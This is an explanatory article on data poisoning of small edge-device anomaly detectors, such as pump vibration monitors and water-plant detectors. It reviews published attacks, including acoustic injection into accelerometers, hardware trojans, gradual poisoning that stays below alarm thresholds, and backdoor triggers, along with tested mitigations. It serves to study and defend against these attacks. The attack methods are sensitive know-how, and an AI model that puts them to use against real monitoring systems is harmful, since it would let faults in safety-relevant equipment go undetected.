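# Cascading data poisoning: from tampered sensor data to errors on edge devices

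## How sensor data becomes a prediction on a small device, and what a poisoning cascade is

An edge device is a device with little memory, computing power or energy that runs a machine-learning model close to the source of its data. Examples include a wristband that flags an irregular heartbeat and a pump sensor that raises an alarm when a bearing wears out. Many edge devices run on microcontrollers, cheap single-chip computers, and engineers call machine learning on such chips TinyML. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) gives typical clock speeds of 40 to 400 MHz and memory use commonly under 1 MB, often between 64 and 256 kB. A phone with 8 GB of memory has about 30,000 times as much as a device with 256 kB.

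Models for small devices usually learn from sensor recordings, so an attacker can affect a model by tampering with those recordings. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. A poisoning cascade is a form of data poisoning in which the corruption enters when sensors collect the data, its effect persists through training, and a later step, such as shrinking the model to fit the device, makes the effect worse. There has been little research on the security of these systems. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted around 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software between 2015 and 2023, and only 9 on TinyML security.

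### A vibration monitor, from bearing to alarm

Suppose a factory wants early warning of bearing damage in a pump. A technician attaches a small battery-powered box to the bearing housing with a magnet. Inside the box, an accelerometer measures vibration, and a microcontroller runs a model and sends an alarm when the vibration is abnormal. The box is similar to real ones. Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani (2022), in *Addressing Gap between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning*, built one around a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller board with 264 KiB of memory. Ferraz (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance at the Edge*, designed a bearing detector for low-cost chips that lack hardware for decimal arithmetic.

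The data passes through four stages on its way to an alarm: collection, training, conversion and inference.

During collection, the accelerometer records how the bearing shakes, and software condenses each recording before any model uses it. Ferraz reduces each one-second window of 64,000 readings to five summary numbers, chosen from sixteen candidates that include the highest peak and the energy in a certain frequency band. Sunaga and colleagues compute a spectrum of 256 values from 1,024 readings, which gives the strength of the vibration at frequencies from 1 to 512 Hz. This condensing limits an attacker, because a disturbance reaches the model only if it changes the summary.

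At this stage, anyone who can walk up to the pump has some access, including the technician, a cleaner or a visiting contractor, and so does whoever runs the network that carries the recordings away. In *SoK*, a survey of edge security, Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) describe such devices as much less protected against manipulation than central systems. The usual checks look for missing readings and impossible values. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, also recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes when the file changes. It can reveal changes made to a recording after the hash was computed, but it can't show whether the accelerometer was measuring an undisturbed bearing.

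Training comes next. Faults are rare and healthy running is plentiful, so detectors of this kind commonly learn from healthy recordings alone. Ferraz starts with 320 healthy windows and keeps 32 of them as prototypes of normal vibration. For a new window u, the detector adds up how similar u is to each stored prototype v and subtracts a threshold ρ:

f(u) = K(v₁, u) + K(v₂, u) + … + K(v₃₂, u) − ρ

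K measures how similar two windows are, from 1 for identical windows down towards 0 as they differ more. A negative f(u) means an alarm. Recordings from bearings with artificial damage are used to set ρ. Sunaga and colleagues instead use an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on healthy vibration, it reproduces healthy vibration well and anything else badly, so the size of the error works as an anomaly score.

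The people with access to training are data engineers, often at an outside supplier. Their standard check is to measure accuracy on recordings they kept out of training. Ferraz, for instance, holds back two healthy bearings and fourteen with real damage in every round of testing.

Conversion then turns the trained model into something that fits the device. Its main tool is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 32. In *TinyML for Acoustic Anomaly Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (2026), a network with 61,825 parameters takes up around 60 kB at 8 bits. At 32 bits it would need four times that, nearly all the memory of a Raspberry Pi Pico. Abushahla and colleagues give the rounding formula:

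q = clamp(round(x / s + z), qmin, qmax)

Here x is the original number and q is the integer that replaces it. The scale s is the step between neighbouring values that the format can represent. The zero-point z is an integer that shifts the range so that a real zero maps exactly to an integer. The clamp replaces any result outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. To use the stored number, the device computes s × (q − z), which is close to x but seldom equal to it.

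With 8 bits, q can run from −128 to 127. Suppose the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, lie between −1.28 and 1.27. Then s is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01 and z can be 0. A weight of 0.734 becomes 73 and converts back to 0.73. A weight of 0.726 also becomes 73, so the difference between the two is lost. If engineers use the smallest and largest weights as the limits, one stray weight of 12.7 increases the step from 0.01 to about 0.055, and all the other weights are rounded more coarsely. Engineers also need a range for the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. They commonly estimate it by feeding in sample recordings, so sensor data enters the pipeline a second time.

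Two other methods shrink the model. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. For example, a network of 60,000 weights might keep only the 30,000 largest. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives a window an anomaly score of 0.82, the student learns to output 0.82 for that window, regardless of how a human labeled it.

A firmware engineer, or a vendor's conversion software, handles this stage. Abushahla and colleagues formulate quantization as the problem of minimising the average error on a test set while keeping the model under a storage limit. The engineer usually applies similar criteria, checking that the converted model fits, runs fast enough, and scores about as well on test data as it did before.

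At inference, the box runs on the pump. The board of Sunaga and colleagues can read the sensor, compute the spectrum and score it every second, then send a 20-byte result by radio. Maintenance staff have physical access to the device, and anyone who controls the update channel can replace the model remotely. Huckelberry and colleagues scored eleven kinds of attack on a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. Tampering with model updates tied for the highest score at 7.5, while backdoors scored 4.2. Checks at this stage are mostly monitoring. Operators track the alarm rate, and the NSA and its partners advise continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs.

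### When the device keeps learning

Many systems keep the model fixed once it is on the device. On-device learning instead updates it there with data collected during use, because conditions change. Sunaga and colleagues trained a detector on a cooling fan in a quiet office. When they ran it near a ventilation fan, it no longer recognised the cooling fan's normal top speed as normal, but a version that retrained on the spot did.

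The learning can be very simple. *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026) describes a monitor for a household appliance that computes its own statistics during an initial phase and then switches to detection. For the pump, such a device might find an average vibration of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and raise an alarm at three standard deviations above average, which is 2.6. If somebody rattles the housing during the initial phase and raises the average to 2.3 and the standard deviation to 0.5, the alarm level rises to 3.8.

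The device of Sunaga and colleagues has a "train" button, which a field engineer presses to declare that the present vibration is the new normal. If the engineer presses it when a bearing is already worn, the model learns the worn bearing's vibration as normal. Such a mistake is hard to catch in advance. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 70 works on on-device learning, lists as one of the field's defining constraints that nobody can validate a solution before it starts operating on site. It adds that labelled data, which a check would need, is scarce there. Sunaga's device also sends only its 20-byte result and not the raw vibration, which reduces radio traffic but leaves people elsewhere with no recording to inspect afterwards.

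Data can also flow back from the field to the server. *On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) combines adaptation on the device with a cloud service for monitoring a whole fleet, curating its data and retraining. In such a system, the data a device records during inference may later become training data.

### Poisoning the monitor

Suppose the contractor who supplies the pump's bearings wants early wear to go unnoticed. The crudest way is to have a worn bearing in place during the weeks when the factory collects its "healthy" recordings, so that the model learns worn vibration as normal. The contractor doesn't need to change any labels, because a system that trains only on healthy data treats everything the sensor records during those weeks as healthy.

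Such a plan might need only a few windows against Ferraz's detector, which chooses as prototypes the 32 windows that are least similar to one another. A single window from a worn bearing among 319 healthy ones would differ from all of them, so the selection rule would favour it. Each later window from the worn bearing would then score higher and come closer to passing as healthy. This follows from the rule but is not an experimental result, and one prototype among 32 may well be too few to prevent the alarm.

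Security researchers call an attack on a detector an availability or untargeted attack if it worsens performance in all cases, and a targeted attack if it worsens performance only in chosen cases. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that availability attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because they cause a large drop.

A backdoor is harder to find because it is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Our contractor could run a small motor beside the pump during collection, so that every recording of the worn bearing also contains a faint hum at 180 Hz. If the attack works, the model learns to treat worn vibration with the hum as normal, but still raises the alarm for worn vibration without it. Later, the contractor switches on the motor to keep the alarm silent. NIST observes that backdoor attacks require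 control of the data both during training, to plant the pattern, and during use, to present it.

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that the model judges correctly. If the monitor judges 960 of 1,000 ordinary windows correctly, its clean accuracy is 96%. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If the contractor plays the hum over 200 windows from a damaged bearing and the monitor raises no alarm on 170, the rate is 85%. This rate should be compared with that of an unpoisoned monitor, which may also miss a few, say 8 of the 200, or 4%. A model can have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that a large network has enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse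 on the rest.

### Control of a sensor, of a dataset, of the training process

Published attacks differ widely in what they let the attacker do, which explains much of the disagreement about how serious poisoning is.

Someone who controls a sensor, as the contractor does, can change what one accelerometer measures, either by hand or with one of the physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated on real sensors. The tampering must register on the accelerometer and survive the reduction to five numbers or a spectrum. It affects only the data that this one box supplies, which is 5% of the training set if twenty pumps contribute equally.

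An attacker who controls the dataset can do much more. A dishonest employee at the data supplier can add, delete, or relabel windows, and can write in values that no physical bearing could produce. The employee can also spread the corruption across all twenty pumps.

An attacker who controls the training process can do even more. They can alter the code, the training objective or the finished weights, and test versions until one behaves as they intend. NIST calls direct manipulation of the model and its parameters "model poisoning", and treats control of training data, of the model and of source code as separate capabilities.

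Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) state in *Threat Modeling for AI* that power over a component gives power over the whole, but typically a weaker power. In their scheme, even an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to the training dataset can only "influence" the model. The contractor's power is more indirect, since a single sensor only contributes to the dataset. An experiment in which the attacker wrote the training code shows that a model with the fault can exist. It shows little about what the contractor could achieve with a motor and a worn bearing, so whether sensor data alone could produce such a model remains an open question.

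### The definition of a cascade

Data poisoning is a cascade when it meets three conditions:

- Entry: the corruption enters at collection, through what a sensor measures or through the recordings on their way to training.
- Persistence: its effect survives training.
- Amplification: the harm is greater after some later stage than it was before that stage.

"Later stage" includes conversion, inference, and any further round of learning on a server or on the device. The investigator chooses beforehand how to measure harm, for example by the attack success rate or the share of real faults that the monitor misses.

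The effect of tampering can persist without being visible. A model might pass every test after training and misbehave only once quantization has rounded its weights, and researchers have built backdoors that work this way. An investigator can establish persistence by rerunning the pipeline without the tampered recordings and with everything else the same. If the later harm disappears, the tampering caused it, and its effect must have persisted through training in some form.

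NIST describes an attack that comes close to meeting the first two conditions. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation, because the signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operators gather this data, and the retrained detector then fails to detect the real attack. Finding out whether any later stage adds to the harm requires a separate measurement.

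### The amplification factor

The amplification factor is the harm after a stage divided by the harm before it, each measured against an unpoisoned counterpart. The counterpart is a model that went through the same stages with the same settings but learned from untampered recordings. Write P for the share of faults that the poisoned monitor misses and C for the share that its clean counterpart misses, with 1 for before the stage and 2 for after it:

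A = (P₂ − C₂) / (P₁ − C₁)

Invented figures for the pump show the possible outcomes. In each row, the full-precision monitor misses 10% of faults if poisoned and 4% if clean, so the harm before conversion is 6 percentage points.

| Effect of conversion | Clean monitor misses, after | Poisoned monitor misses, after | Harm, before → after | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the poisoning worse | 5% | 23% | 6 → 18 points | 3 |
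| Passes it on unchanged | 10% | 16% | 6 → 6 points | 1 |
| Partly cleans the model | 5% | 7% | 6 → 2 points | 0.33 |

The middle row shows why the poisoned monitor has to be compared with a clean one. Conversion made both monitors worse by the same amount, with the poisoned one going from 10% to 16%. The poisoning persisted through conversion but was not amplified by it, as the poisoned monitor's results alone would suggest.

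The factors for successive stages multiply. If fine-tuning on fresh recordings halves the harm from 6 points to 3, and conversion then triples it to 9, the two stages together have a factor of 1.5. If fine-tuning instead cuts the harm from 6 points to 1 and conversion raises it to 3, this is still a cascade under the definition, even though the monitor ends up safer than it was right after training. It seems right to count it, because anyone who tested the model after fine-tuning would have had good reason to think the problem was nearly gone.

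The ratio is undefined when the harm before a stage is zero, as with a backdoor that stays dormant until quantization. When that harm is small, the ratio is mostly noise. On 300 test windows, a miss rate around 5% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a measured initial harm of 1 point could easily be chance, and any factor computed from it is unreliable. A large initial harm limits the ratio, because a backdoor that succeeds 90% of the time after training can gain at most 10 points in later stages. A factor is therefore hard to interpret unless the harms before and after the stage are reported with it.

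The factor's value also depends on the measure used. For example, quantization could leave the overall miss rate unchanged but double a backdoor's attack success rate, which would give a factor of 1 for the miss rate and 2 for the attack success rate.

### Two other things that people call amplification

Writers on poisoning often say that an attack is amplified when a few corrupted samples do a lot of damage. In a NIST presentation on generative AI, Vassilev says that corrupting about 0.001% of the data can be enough to induce failures. Amplification in this sense compares the amount of corruption with the harm it does, whereas the amplification factor compares the harm before and after a stage. Suppose three bad windows out of 320, under 1% of the data, raise the monitor's miss rate by 20 points. If the increase is still 20 points after conversion, the factor is 1 and there is no cascade.

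The word is also used when one faulty model goes out to many devices. A manufacturer that installs the poisoned monitor on 5,000 pumps multiplies the number of missed faults by 5,000, which may matter more to the factories than anything else about the attack. But each monitor is only as bad as before, so the factor is again 1. NSA and its partners warn that bad data can also reach further models when somebody builds a new model on top of a compromised one. Fine-tuning and distillation change the model, so the harm per device can go up or down, and it makes sense to compute a factor in these cases.

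### Hard cases

Poisoning is deliberate, so a sensor that someone accidentally miscalibrated to read 10% low does not cause a poisoning cascade, even though the error enters at collection, can persist through training, and may well get worse at a later stage. The accidental version has an older name, "data cascades", which Sambasivan et al. (2021) defined as compounding events that start from data issues and cause harm downstream. They interviewed 53 people who build AI for high-stakes uses such as health care and road safety, and 92% had encountered at least one. Causes included cameras that wind had moved and medical scanners that had missed their yearly service, and some cascades took two to three years to come to light.

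Moving a board even slightly can be enough to cause false alarms. *TinyOL* (2021) describes putting a board back on the fan that had supplied its training data, as close to its old position as possible. The small remaining difference shifted the model's errors so far that a fixed threshold would have produced too many false alarms.

An accidental fault and a deliberate one can produce identical recordings, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the data. The NSA and its partners suggest as a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be natural drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. But if the contractor loosened a mounting a little every week, the tampering would pass as drift. Intent doesn't affect the measurement, so an engineer can compute the amplification factor the same way for an honest mistake as for an attack.

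A backdoor that somebody inserts only at conversion fails the entry condition, so it is not a cascade. Suppose the vendor's conversion software secretly changes a few weights. The pump monitor may then behave exactly as it would if the contractor's hum had poisoned its training data, and the factory would suffer the same loss, but the recordings and the trained model were sound. NIST calls this model poisoning. Converting the trained model again with trustworthy software fixes the problem, whereas a model that learned from bad recordings would carry the fault into every new conversion. Backdoors that quantization activates are a borderline case. They are cascades only if an attacker can plant them by tampering with sensor data, without any control over training.

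Security researchers call an attack evasion when somebody alters an input only at inference. For example, the contractor might slip a piece of foam under the accelerometer on the day the bearing starts to fail. The monitor misses the fault, but the model isn't corrupted, and the monitor works again when the foam comes out. If the device updates its model while the foam is in place, however, the damped vibration becomes training data, and the same act is now tampering at collection. Whether it grows into a cascade depends on what the next updates do with that data. Classifying an attack therefore requires knowing both the physical act and whether the device was learning at the time.

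In the last case, two unrelated faults coincide. The contractor has poisoned the recordings, and an engineer has chosen a poor range for quantization, which clips the strongest vibrations. The monitor on the pump now performs much worse than the one in the laboratory. To find out whether this is a cascade, the engineer has to convert a clean model with the same poor range. If the clean model loses as many points as the poisoned one, as in the middle row of the table, the faults only add up and there is no cascade. If the poisoned model loses more, the clipping has made the poisoning worse. That is a cascade even though nobody planned it, because the definition requires a deliberate act only at collection.

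## Tampering at the sensor: what reaches the training data

An attacker can corrupt training data through a sensor in three ways. The first is to disturb the sensor so that it reports something that did not happen. With the pump monitor, the attacker could do this by aiming a loudspeaker at the accelerometer. The second is to take over the sensor or its connection and send invented readings, which the attacker could do by swapping the monitor for a reprogrammed one. The third is to create misleading conditions that a working sensor then records accurately. For example, the attacker could leave a worn bearing in place while the factory records what it believes is a healthy pump.

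| Route | What the attacker can write into the data | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the sensor | A distortion on top of the real readings, such as a false peak in a vibration spectrum | The sensor must respond to the disturbance, which can produce only certain distortions |
| Sending false readings | Any value the data format allows, but only for the sensors the attacker controls | Other sensors measure the same process and may contradict the false values |
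| Staging the scene | An accurate recording of a misleading situation | The recording can contain only what real objects and machines produce |

### Disturbing the sensor

A chip-sized accelerometer measures the movement of a tiny mass on springs. Loud sound at a suitable pitch also moves the mass, and the chip reports this as acceleration. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, measured the effect on a common accelerometer on a machine that was switched off. The sound created a false peak in the vibration spectrum. Changing the pitch moved the peak, and changing the loudness altered its height but hardly its position, so an attacker can set its position and height separately. Ultrasound, which people can't hear, also worked, although the sensor was more sensitive to audible sound.

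The false vibration is much slower than the sound that causes it. The device took 100 readings a second, so the spectrum of its readings can't show anything above 50 Hz. A faster oscillation shows up as a slower one, much as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film.

A single tone adds one peak to the existing vibration. That is enough to imitate an unbalanced fan, whose fault appears as an extra peak. A fault that weakens an existing vibration, or one that spreads energy over many frequencies as a rough bearing often does, would probably be much harder to imitate this way. Ino and colleagues note that accelerometers of the same model often behave differently, so they took all their measurements with one sensor. An attacker who practises on a sensor bought separately might therefore find that the same sound affects the factory's sensor differently.

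Attackers can also tamper with sensors through electrical wiring, not just with sound. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes an attack that feeds a signal into the ground wire of a building's power supply. The wire acts as an antenna and alters the sensor's analog signal before the device digitises it, even when the attacker is in another room. Voltage regulators don't filter the signal out because it causes no suspicious fluctuation between the live and ground wires. The pump monitor runs on a battery, so this attack wouldn't work on it unless somebody connected it to the mains.

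These attacks depend on weaknesses that the sensor's designers left by accident. *SenTrojan* (2026) notes that these often vary across sensor models, hardware versions and surroundings, and proposes building one in on purpose. Someone with access to the sensor before installation adds a hidden circuit that a specific physical signal later activates. The attacker needs no access to the software and can also affect sensors that resist ordinary signal injection. A parts supplier like the pump's contractor would be well placed to do this. Both works deal with false readings during operation, but neither trains a model on them.

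### How a false vibration became a normal state

Ino and colleagues did train a model on false readings. Their target builds on the on-device detector of Sunaga and colleagues, and it is an autoencoder with 800 inputs, 10 hidden units and 800 outputs. For an input x, its output is

y = G(x·α + b)·β

where G is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights α and b keep their initial values, and the device learns only β, which comes to 8,000 numbers. It can update β with each new recording without storing the old ones, so the method suits devices with little memory.

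A single network this simple can't represent several kinds of normal vibration well. A fan with two speeds, for example, has two normal states. The detector therefore keeps several small autoencoders, or sub-models, and trains one for each normal state.

To determine when to train another sub-model, the detector keeps a running average of the recordings used to train a sub-model and another of those that arrive afterwards. It tracks the distance between the two averages, scaled so that 1 is the distance from the first average to the last training recording. When the distance passes a threshold, which Ino and colleagues set at 2, the detector treats this as a change in conditions and trains a new sub-model on the new data.

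After installation, the user starts a training phase, runs the machine in all its normal modes for a while, and then switches the detector to monitoring. Ino and colleagues assume that the user looks only at the verdicts, "normal" or "abnormal", and never at the sensor data or at what the detector has learned.

The attack takes place during the training phase. While the machine runs normally, the detector trains its first sub-model. The attacker then plays a sound that makes the accelerometer report the vibration of a particular fault. The distance between the averages grows until it passes the threshold, and the detector trains a second sub-model on the false vibration. The attacker then turns the sound off. When the real fault occurs weeks later, the second sub-model reproduces its vibration well, so the detector reports that the machine is normal.

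To test this, the researchers glued two identical cooling fans together, one above the other, and mounted the accelerometer on top. They attached a weight to one blade of the upper fan to unbalance it. Running only the lower fan represented the normal state, and running only the upper fan represented the fault, which differed from the normal state by an extra peak at about 3 Hz. When they ran the lower fan with the sound on, the accelerometer recorded a spectrum that resembled the unbalanced fan's.

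Without the attack, the detector accepted the normal fan and flagged the unbalanced one, but after the attack it accepted both. Both runs used the same error threshold, so the poisoned recordings account for the difference. In an earlier experiment, the same group used sound to poison a single-model detector, which also missed the fault.

These results show the first two parts of a cascade on this rig: the corruption entered through a sensor, and its effect persisted after training. The experiment had no later stage that could have amplified the harm.

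### Why one poisoned sub-model is enough

The detector's decision rule explains why the attack doesn't need to damage the healthy sub-model. Let e₁(x), …, eₖ(x) be the errors that the k existing sub-models make on a recording x. The detector takes the smallest of them and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold θ:

alarm if min(e₁(x), …, eₖ(x)) > θ

A poisoned sub-model adds one more error, eₚ(x), to the list. Adding a number to a list can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it:

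min(e₁(x), …, eₖ(x), eₚ(x)) ≤ min(e₁(x), …, eₖ(x))

So if the threshold and the other sub-models stay the same, the poisoned sub-model can suppress alarms but can't cause any. For example, if θ is 1.0 and the healthy sub-model's error on a worn bearing is 3.0, the detector normally raises an alarm. If the poisoned sub-model's error on the same recording is 0.6, the minimum falls to 0.6 and the detector raises no alarm. For a cracked fan blade, the two errors might be 3.0 and 2.5. The minimum is then 2.5, so the detector still catches this fault even though it misses the worn bearing.

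Tests on healthy recordings can't expose the attack, because every recording that passed before still passes, so the false-alarm rate can only stay the same or fall. An engineer would have to test the detector with that particular fault, or notice that it has learned two normal states for a machine that has only one.

The argument holds for any number of honest sub-models. Ino and colleagues tested a machine with only one normal state, but they say the attack works with any number of normal states, and the inequality supports this. The designers also could not simply use the average or largest error instead of the smallest. A recording from the fan's high speed should fit the high-speed sub-model but may fit the low-speed one badly, so a rule that required a good fit with every sub-model would raise frequent false alarms.

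The inequality doesn't guarantee that eₚ(x) will fall below θ when the real fault arrives. That depends on how closely the sound imitates the fault and how high the threshold is. The evidence on this is limited, because Ino and colleagues tested one rig with one type of fault and set the threshold by hand. They call the threshold provisional and say that in practice it should be set automatically by the developer's rules. Because the imitation was imperfect, a lower threshold might have triggered the alarm. They also plot the error over time, showing that the alarm did not go off, but give no attack success rate.

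The accelerometer was connected to a small Raspberry Pi computer, but a PC computed the spectra and ran the detector. This could matter because the threshold was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and depending on how the inputs are scaled, rounding errors in the arithmetic that microcontrollers commonly use could be of a similar size. The sound in the poisoning run was audible, so the experiment did not show that the attack would go unnoticed by someone standing nearby. The detector also used only one of the accelerometer's three axes. A real imbalance and a sound might well affect the three differently, in which case a defender could compare the axes to help tell them apart.

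### Sending false readings

Someone who controls a sensor's output can write any value they like, without having to find a sound or a current that produces the right distortion. But industrial plants are difficult to attack this way because they have many sensors, and physical laws connect what those sensors measure.

If a water tank has a base of 2 square metres and a litre more flows in than out each second, the level rises by 3 cm per minute. An attacker who controls the level sensor can report a steady level, but this will contradict the flow meter readings. A detector trained on how level and flow normally relate will flag the mismatch, unless the attacker has already poisoned its training data so that it treats the mismatch as normal.

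Two studies of whether such detectors can be poisoned disagree at first sight. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that the detectors resisted poisoning, while *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported poisoning them successfully.

Both used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The dataset contains 51 signals recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. In many of the attacks, someone falsifies a sensor reading so that the controller operates the plant in a harmful way. For instance, if the level sensor in a full tank shows that the tank is nearly empty, the controller keeps the water running until the tank overflows.

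The detector in both studies is an autoencoder that learns the normal relations between several signals. Operators retrain it regularly to keep up with drift, as in the attack that NIST describes. The attacker controls a sensor and may have replaced it, reprogrammed it or tapped its cable. The attacker must send the same false value to the controller and the detector. Both studies also assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights.

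The operators retrain only on data that raised no alarm, so an attacker has to move towards the planned false readings gradually. The simpler of the two methods in these studies starts with normal readings and moves halfway towards the false ones. If this would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise the readings enter the training data, the detector retrains, and the attacker takes the next step from there. The other method calculates how each change in the poisoned readings would alter the trained weights, and chooses changes that bring the detector closer to accepting the attack.

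The fan detector of Ino and colleagues is at a disadvantage here. A sudden change in a SWaT signal raises an alarm, and the operators leave the change out of the training data. A sudden change during the fan detector's training phase instead makes the detector train a new sub-model, so the attacker can play the complete false fault at once.

Poisoning the data at the water plant is even harder because the detector examines overlapping stretches of it. Each false reading appears in several stretches and has to fit with the readings before and after it. The attacker must also avoid distorting the model so much that it raises alarms on normal data, which would draw attention.

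### What changed between 2020 and 2021

Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks from the SWaT recordings and could not poison the detector into accepting any of them at full strength. Many of the false values were far outside the range of the training data. In one attack, a level sensor's reading reached 1.81 on a scale where its highest value in training was 1.

They then weakened the attacks, and four of the ten got through. Three needed only one or two poisoned sequences. The fourth needed none because it was already too small to raise an alarm. But adding two related signals to the model blocked the first three, and lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 blocked the fourth. The other six attacks failed even at the lowest strength tested.

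The 2021 study tested seven of the same ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. All seven succeeded with the simpler method and the shortest stretches of data, and each used between 1 and 11 poisoned sequences.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) | Kravchik and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, on water level, flow and pressure | Seven, on water level only |
| Source of the attack data | The recorded attacks, then weakened versions | The same manipulations, re-created on clean training data |
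| Signals in each model | Two, or four in some retests | Three or four |
| Length of the stretches | 2 time steps | 2, 10, 20 and 30 time steps |
| Alarm threshold | 0.2, and 0.1 in one retest | 0.2, and 0.1 for three attacks |
| Result | None of ten at full strength; four when weakened, all later blocked | Simpler method: 25 of 28 combinations of attack and length; gradient method: 20 of 28 |

For attack 33, which makes a tank appear fuller than it is, the poisoning failed in the 2020 study even with a much weakened attack, but succeeded in the 2021 study with one or two poisoned sequences. The number of signals can't explain the difference, because both studies used a model of the same four signals.

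The biggest change is probably the attack data. The recordings show what the falsified sensor reported during an attack, but not what it would have reported otherwise. Kravchik and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing values, judged the results too imprecise, and instead applied the same manipulations to clean data from normal operation. This gave the attacker known start and end points, and may have made the task easier in another way. In a recorded attack, the plant has already responded to the false readings, so valves, pumps and flows have changed too. In the re-created version, the other signals presumably still look normal, so the detector has to accept one abnormal signal instead of several. The retraining procedure also changed, and neither study tested these changes separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

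Given these differences, the two results are compatible. The 2020 experiments don't show that such detectors are immune, since the later attacks succeeded against much the same design. The attacks that actually took place at SWaT were not among those tested in 2021, so the 2021 results don't show that an attacker could have hidden those attacks. Both groups calculated the false readings on stored data rather than poisoning a running plant, and both acknowledge that their methods were too slow to use in real time.

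In experiments on artificial wave signals, the detector's training data strongly limited how far an attacker could falsify a reading. When the false value stayed within the signal's usual range, the gradient method could usually shift it by 0.9, almost the full height of the wave. When the false value went beyond the highest level in the training data, the shift reached only about 0.4, partly because the network's design kept its output from going more than 0.5 above the usual range. Many of these tests also needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. An attacker who has to send false readings for that long risks the process drifting or an operator noticing.

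### Which mitigations the SWaT studies tested

Lowering the alarm threshold worked as a defense in both studies. It forces the attacker to take smaller steps, and below a certain threshold the attack becomes impossible. Kravchik and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false alarms. A noisier plant would probably leave less room to lower the threshold.

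Longer stretches of data also helped against poisoning. Attack 16, in which the reported level falls by a millimetre per second, succeeded with stretches of 2 time steps but failed with 10, 20 and 30. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single time steps to between 0.824 and 0.831 with the longer stretches. But even with 30 time steps, the simpler method still succeeded in six cases out of seven, though it needed up to 39 poisoned sequences.

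The third mitigation combines two detectors, one for short stretches of data and one for long stretches, and raises an alarm if either flags the data. For a shift of 0.5, the short-stretch detector alone accepted the attack after 8 poisoned sequences, the long-stretch detector alone after 5, and the pair after 62. The pair's rule is the reverse of the fan detector's, which passes a recording if any one sub-model accepts it. Kravchik and colleagues tested the pair only on artificial signals, so it is unknown whether it would do as well at SWaT.

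Adding related signals blocked three attacks in 2020, but it looks less reliable because attacks succeeded in 2021 against models with three or four signals. The value of extra sensors also depends on who controls them. According to the 2021 study, redundant sensors protect against faults but not necessarily against an attacker, since they often share the same location and supplier.

### When the plant reacts to the lie

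Stored data is a limited test because it doesn't change in response to the false readings. In a real plant, the controller acts on them. If the attacker starts to report a slightly low water level, the controller lets in more water, the true level rises, and the flow meters register the change. The attacker's next false reading then has to be consistent with the changes that the previous one helped cause.

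Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, 2022) extended the earlier work to two more water-system datasets and to a simulated chemical plant that reacts to the attack. They report that the simulation showed a system under active control is hard to poison, because the plant's response can make the poison easier to detect and the attack less effective. This suggests that success rates measured on stored data are too high for plants of this kind.

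The pump monitor has no such protection. It only measures vibration, so a false reading changes nothing in the factory. It also has a single sensor, so there is no flow meter to check its readings against. The simple, cheap monitors that edge devices are often used for lack both of the physical limits that make the water plant difficult to poison.

A monitor that learns on the device gets all its training data from its own sensor, so the share of poisoned data is limited mainly by how long the attacker keeps tampering. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) argues that researchers should take large poisoned shares seriously because training data often comes from sensors and industrial equipment that attackers can compromise. It adds that altering many points slightly is often better for an attacker than altering a few points a lot. This takes slightly more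 resources, but the attack is less likely to stand out and lead the victim to discard the whole training set.

### Staging the scene

An attacker who stages the scene leaves the sensor alone. The worn bearing in the pump really does vibrate, and the accelerometer measures it correctly. A second accelerometer, a microphone and a thermometer would all give consistent readings, because they would be measuring the same worn bearing. Checking sensors against one another, which is the water plant's main protection, therefore can't reveal the deception. However, the attacker can introduce only data that real physical events can produce, and may have little control over which recordings end up in the training set or how people label them.

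Most research on staging concerns vehicles, which collect training data on public roads where anybody can place an object. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists physical poisoning as a separate category, in which sensors capture a pattern that the attacker has placed in the world.

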